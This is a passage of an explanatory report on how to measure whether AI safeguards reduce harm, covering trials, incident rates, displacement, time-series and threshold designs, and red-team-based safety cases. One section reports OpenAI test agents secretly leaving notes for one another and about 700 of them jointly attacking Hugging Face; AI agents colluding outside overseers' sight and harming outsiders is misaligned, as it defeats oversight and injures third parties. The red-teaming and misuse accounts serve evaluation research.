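Unpublished studies are common in related research. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that the reports companies publish with their models often don't say whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Another said that contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on bargaining power. An academic team that needs the company's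 permission for its next study may not be able to insist on that right.

Preregistration makes selective reporting easier to detect. Before the trial starts, the organisers deposit a dated plan with an independent registry. The plan states the primary outcome, the analysis and the stopping rules. They can still depart from it, but they have to explain why. The plan for testing a confirmation step can be public, but publishing one for a filter against dangerous requests might help attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes host a secure registry for such cases and review the methods before data collection begins.

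Outside access to the data also matters. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which other researchers reanalysed published data. They reached the same broad conclusion in 74% of cases, but closely matched the original estimate in only 34%. The paper also cites evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code.

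A reasonable arrangement would be for the company to operate the safeguard while an independent team assigns the groups, receives the outcome data and does the main analysis. The contract should let that team publish whatever it finds. The company could have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to ask the team to remove personal data or security details, but no veto over the conclusions. If the raw files are too sensitive to share, the independent team could analyse them on the company's own systems.

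Independent funding helps too, but it does not guarantee good reporting, as the second Kenyan trial's inconsistent account of its exclusions shows.

### What laws and commitments ask for

Recent rules deal mainly with evaluating models and disclosing the results. Paskov and colleagues state that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. AI companies have also made voluntary commitments, such as "responsible scaling policies", that tie their decisions to risk thresholds and evaluation results.

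A requirement to evaluate a model does not by itself require developers to show that a safeguard reduces harm among users. Paskov and colleagues observe that the evaluations this system relies on mostly compare AI models with one another and often do not measure effects on people.

Whether a particular rule goes further depends on what it requires companies to show. A rule on crisis referrals might require only that a chatbot has one, or that the referral appears when a tester mentions suicide. A company could show either without tracking any users. If the rule required evidence that the referral reduces self-harm, the company would need outcome data and a credible comparison group.

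Regulators could ask for such evidence without adding much work when a company already plans to introduce a safeguard in phases. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased releases an underused opportunity for research. The company could turn such a release into a stepped-wedge trial by randomizing the order in which groups get the safeguard.

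## Harms that a randomised trial cannot count

The confirmation step suits a randomised trial because data losses are fairly common, happen to the company's own users and mostly come from honest mistakes. The company is also free to leave half of its teams without the step. Many of the most feared AI harms lack at least one of these features. Organisers then have to use weaker methods, which rely on an assumption they must defend instead of random assignment.

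### Harms that are too rare

Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 and a safeguard halves that rate. Detecting that reduction would take about 470,000 people per group by the usual sample-size formula, before any allowance for clustering. A trial with 15,000 people per group would average one or two events in the comparison group and fewer than one in the safeguard group, so it could easily record none.

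The rule of three, which put a limit on the risk in the Woebot trial, comes from the chance that *n* independent users all escape harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper limit on the rate is 3/*n*. With no events among 30,000 users, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 50 people harmed among 500,000 users in every period as long as the trial. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples above 30 to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

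The rule assumes that the organisers would have noticed every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a result of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. If the company's checks find only half of all cases, the limit for 30,000 users doubles to 1 in 5,000. The rule also cannot show whether the safeguard works, because both groups could have zero events whether the safeguard prevents the harm, does nothing or makes it more common.

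A single catastrophe is even harder to interpret. Estimating a rate requires counting comparable opportunities for the event, and nobody can say whether to count years, users, model releases or something else. The company will also repair whatever failed, so the following year is not another trial of the same system. Even if years were the agreed unit and the system stayed the same, one event in one year would be compatible with a rate anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

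A single event also cannot show that a safeguard works. If the safeguard has no effect and the groups are equal in size, any event that occurs has a 50% chance of being in the comparison group. Reaching the usual 5% significance threshold would take six independent events, all in the comparison group.

#### Incident counts with a denominator

The best substitute for a trial of a rare harm is to count incidents across a whole product, or several companies' products, and divide by the amount of use, which for an AI agent could be the number of tasks it carried out. Suppose a company records 12 serious incidents in 40 million tasks before it introduces a safeguard and 9 in 60 million tasks afterwards. The rate halves, from 0.30 to 0.15 per million tasks. But with so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 79% to a rise of about 19%.

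This comparison assumes that the company finds the same share of incidents in both periods and that the tasks are equally risky in both. It would fail if many new customers used the agent only to draft emails, because the denominator would grow without much added risk. Detection bias can also reverse the result, for example if a well-publicised accident prompts people to report incidents they would once have ignored.

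Voluntary reports do not provide a usable rate of harm. Guidance for drug regulation advises against using them to say how frequent a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in trials instead, although this can make a side effect that no trial observed look more common than it is. A lack of reports is equally hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* points out that if 99% of a town's residents say they have had no burglary, burglaries are probably rare there, but the same answer is much weaker evidence if only 10% of residents have replied.

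The same problem affects public collections of AI failures. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations that had credible evidence and a public record of all or much of the exchange. They ran these conversations through ten moderation systems to see which ones the systems would have flagged, ran corrected versions to count false alarms, and found a significant gap in protection. This is a sensible use of incident data because it tests filters on failures of real products. But the data include only publicised failures, so they cannot show how often such failures occur or how many people a filter would protect.

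### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a user who deletes the wrong folder by accident, people who misuse an AI system on purpose will look for another way when a safeguard stops them. They may open a new account, change their methods or switch to another provider. This displacement can make a safeguard look much more effective than it is.

Suppose people use one chatbot for 1,000 successful frauds a month, and a new filter cuts this to 400. The company's records show a fall of 60%. If half of the 600 blocked frauds succeed with another company's model, the total is 700, and the real fall is 30%.

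Random assignment does not solve this problem and may add to it. If only half of all accounts have the filter, some of the blocked fraudsters will move to accounts without it. This raises the comparison group's count and exaggerates the benefit further. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) write in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that researchers can seldom test content moderation this way, because malicious users could exploit the experiment and the unmoderated posts could hurt people.

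A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how little a refusal may prevent. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI can observe users only while they use its products, so it cannot tell how many others left for good.

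Displacement is often incomplete. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit, a discussion site, took action against them. Both had far fewer active users, newcomers and posts on the new sites. The users who moved posted more often than the old average, but mainly because they had been the most active to begin with. Those who could be matched across sites posted less than before. Former members of r/The_Donald became more toxic and more hostile towards their usual targets, while the changes among former members of r/Incels were mostly not statistically significant. A count of posts would therefore show a clear benefit for both communities, but would not show the increased hostility in one of them.

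#### Interrupted time series

To allow for displacement, evaluators have to measure harm wherever it occurs. For a fraud filter, they could use losses reported by all banks instead of fraudulent requests to one chatbot. In an interrupted time series, evaluators use many measurements from before the safeguard to predict what would have happened without it, then compare the prediction with what happened. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, this method can allow for an existing trend and regular seasonal changes.

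*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those operating at the time. Visits to the seized addresses fell by 80% to 90%, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40%, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Twenty-five of the 48 services came back, half of them within 19 hours. After a second wave of seizures in May 2023, all 11 services returned and the effect on attacks was minimal.

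Measuring only visits to the seized addresses would have greatly overestimated the benefit, and stopping after a month would have missed how quickly it faded. Vu and colleagues avoided the first mistake by combining attack records from two academic monitoring networks, a security company and the services' own published counts. Each source misses some attacks, but all of them indicated that the effect was brief.

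An interrupted time series is reliable only if the earlier pattern would have continued and nothing else changed at the same time. Both conditions are doubtful here. Police tend to act just before Christmas, when attacks normally increase, and the two years of attack data contain only one earlier Christmas. The police also made arrests and set up decoy websites around the same time, so the fall in attacks reflects the whole campaign, not just the seizures.

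For the method to work, the effect must also be large compared with the normal variation in the series. A filter on one chatbot that prevented 1% of a country's online fraud would be valuable, but its effect would probably be too small to detect in monthly totals.

### One event with many participants

An AI system can hurt people who have never used it. They belong to neither group in a trial, so a record of what happens to users will not include them. A single event may also involve many users or agents, which makes it easy to count the wrong thing.

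In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation METR, also treats the attack as one coordinated hack that lasted several days.

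This counts as one event when estimating a rate. The agents influenced one another, so their actions were not 700 separate pieces of evidence about how often agents attack outsiders. Counting each agent separately would give 700 harmful outcomes among 1,200, or 58%, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. The design effect leads to the same conclusion. If all members of a cluster share the same outcome, the intracluster correlation is 1 and the design effect for 1,200 agents is 1,200, so the cluster provides only as much information as one independent observation.

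The number of agents and the damage to the victim still matter for describing how severe the event was. A company should record severity separately from frequency, because a safeguard might make attacks smaller without making them rarer.

The denominator of an attack rate has to match the unit of analysis. Suppose a company improves the separation between its agents and then completes 300 test runs, each with 1,200 agents, without an attack. If the company counts runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 attack per 100 runs. If it counts all 360,000 agents, the limit falls to 1 per 120,000 agents, but that would be justified only if the agents in each run could not affect one another, which is what the company is trying to find out.

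A trial of a safeguard against such attacks would have to randomise whole runs, and would need far more runs than there are attacks to prevent. The best substitute is to investigate each event thoroughly and count its early signs across all runs. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, two months before the attack. A company can count the runs in which agents communicate without permission, and test whether a safeguard makes such runs less frequent. Like other intermediate outcomes, this count can mislead if the safeguard stops only harmless communication.

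### Safeguards that everyone must have

A company cannot withhold a safeguard that the law requires, or one it has promised to every user. It may still be able to randomise encouragement to use an optional part, such as a parental alert. If it can't do that either, the best substitute for a randomised trial depends on how it introduces the safeguard. When everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, an interrupted time series may be the only option. When places get it on different dates, or software applies it only above a certain score, evaluators can make a better comparison.

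#### Staggered launches

Suppose a law takes effect in one country in January and in its neighbour a year later. Over the first six months, the share of users who suffer a given harm falls from 4.0% to 3.3% in the first country and from 4.4% to 4.1% in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

(3.3 − 4.0) − (4.1 − 4.4) = −0.4 percentage points.

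The countries can start with different levels of harm, but the method assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both without the law. This is the parallel trends assumption. Evaluators can check whether harm followed the same trend in both countries in earlier years, though this does not prove that the pattern would have continued.

The assumption often fails when governments or companies act first where a problem has just become unusually bad. Harm would probably have fallen there anyway after such a peak. A stepped-wedge trial prevents this by randomising the order in which places get the safeguard. With several launch dates, evaluators should also compare each new place with places still waiting for the safeguard. If they instead used places where the safeguard was already running and its benefit was still growing, later launches would look less effective than they were.

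Researchers used a similar comparison, with a single launch, to judge an advertising campaign by the UK's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, people in the UK who searched online for denial-of-service attacks saw adverts warning that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that attacks on UK targets stayed level during the campaign, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

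The apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped, which makes coincidence less likely. But only one country had adverts, so anything else that happened in the UK over those months could have contributed. The adverts also targeted people searching from the UK, while the outcome was attacks on victims in the UK, and these overlap only partly. When other European countries tried the same approach, the short-term results were mixed.

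#### Comparisons just above and below a threshold

Many filters score each message for how likely it is to break a rule, and act only when the score passes a threshold. A message just above the threshold may be almost identical to one just below it, yet only the first triggers the safeguard. A regression discontinuity design compares what happens after each. It does not require withholding the safeguard from anyone who would otherwise have had it.

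Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, and above a higher threshold deleted them and warned the author. The thresholds did not decide every case, because users could report a comment with a lower score and other systems could protect one with a higher score. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted, which is also how a trial's complier effect is calculated.

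Among people with no recent violations, deletion led Facebook to hide or delete 0.12 fewer of their comments per person over the next seven days (95% interval 0.08 to 0.15), a reduction of about half from the average of 0.23 among those just below the threshold. Some of the reduction came from posting less, since these users also wrote about a third fewer comments that week. After 28 days the difference in commenting was small and uncertain, but the reduction in rule-breaking persisted, at 0.19 per person (0.09 to 0.29).

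Deleting a comment also reduced later rule-breaking, including by people other than the comment's author, in discussions that had 20 or fewer comments at the time. In longer discussions, the effect was too uncertain to interpret. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on what people did next, but it may still have protected readers from seeing it.

The method assumes that messages on the two sides of the threshold would have led to the same outcomes without the safeguard. This assumption fails if people can control exactly which side their messages fall on, or if another measure starts at the same score. The method also estimates the effect only near the threshold. Deleting a borderline insult may change its author's behaviour more or less than deleting an explicit threat, and the study cannot measure the difference. Because Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold,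 the estimates measure only what deletion adds to hiding. The outcome was further action by Facebook's moderation systems, which is only an indirect measure of harm.

An AI company could use the same design for a chatbot that shows a crisis line when a conversation's risk score passes a threshold. The company would need to follow up with users on both sides of the threshold, and it would learn nothing about users with the highest scores, who may need help most.

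### From red-team results to expected harm

Developers cannot use any of these methods to estimate how much harm a new model will cause before anyone has used it. They can instead write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safety case could connect red-team results to an estimate of expected harm. The researchers, who include staff of Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, use a hypothetical developer and leave open which harm it wants to prevent.

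The developer first sets the highest level of expected harm it will accept. Experts then write requests that represent what a person would need to ask to cause the harm. A red team tries to get useful answers to these requests from the protected model, and the developer records how long each member takes to get each answer. The developer tests some safeguards separately. For instance, red-team members keep their accounts when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the estimated delay from a ban to their recorded times.

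The next step converts this delay into harm. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the average damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected annual harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with no AI assistant and again with the protected one. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift. Safeguards affect *R* through *p*(*t*), because they make each stage of an attempt take longer, and some people will run out of time or patience before they succeed.

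In this invented example there are 100 attempts a year. The percentages are the chances of success.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 attempts that last 10 weeks | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 attempts that last 30 weeks | 1.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.28 | 1.80 | 0.66 |

The safeguards reduce the number of successful attempts the assistant adds each year from 1.52 to 0.38, which removes three-quarters of the added harm. The developer multiplies 0.38 by the damage per success and compares the result with its limit.

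Red-teaming informs only the last column. Experts use tests of the model's abilities to estimate the middle column, and rely on their own judgement for the number of attempts, the damage, people's patience and the chance of success without AI. If there were really 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the assistant would add 3.8 successes a year. The safeguards would still remove three-quarters of the added harm, but the developer might be far over its limit.

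Several other links in the example safety case also rest on judgement. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence that the test requests represent real misuse and that the model's assumptions are cautious enough. Experts must also interpret the capability tests to conclude that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices in one way. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them cautious. One of these assumptions is that the number of attempts is fixed, which leaves out people who would try only because an assistant made it look easy.

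The calculation's treatment of displacement can mislead. If another company already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, the chance of success is high even without the developer's assistant. The calculated harm added by the assistant is then small, however weak its safeguards are. That may be a fair account of the developer's own contribution, but it does not mean the public is safe.

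The developer in the example keeps red-teaming after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and with their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit. A correction within a month would therefore be soon enough, but this conclusion also depends on the estimates of how long an attempt takes.

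They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more helpful than no model. It is most useful for showing a developer which estimates determine the conclusion, and therefore where better data would help. Incident counts with a good denominator could replace some of the guesswork about the number of attempts. The approach works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because the damage could occur before the developer could respond.
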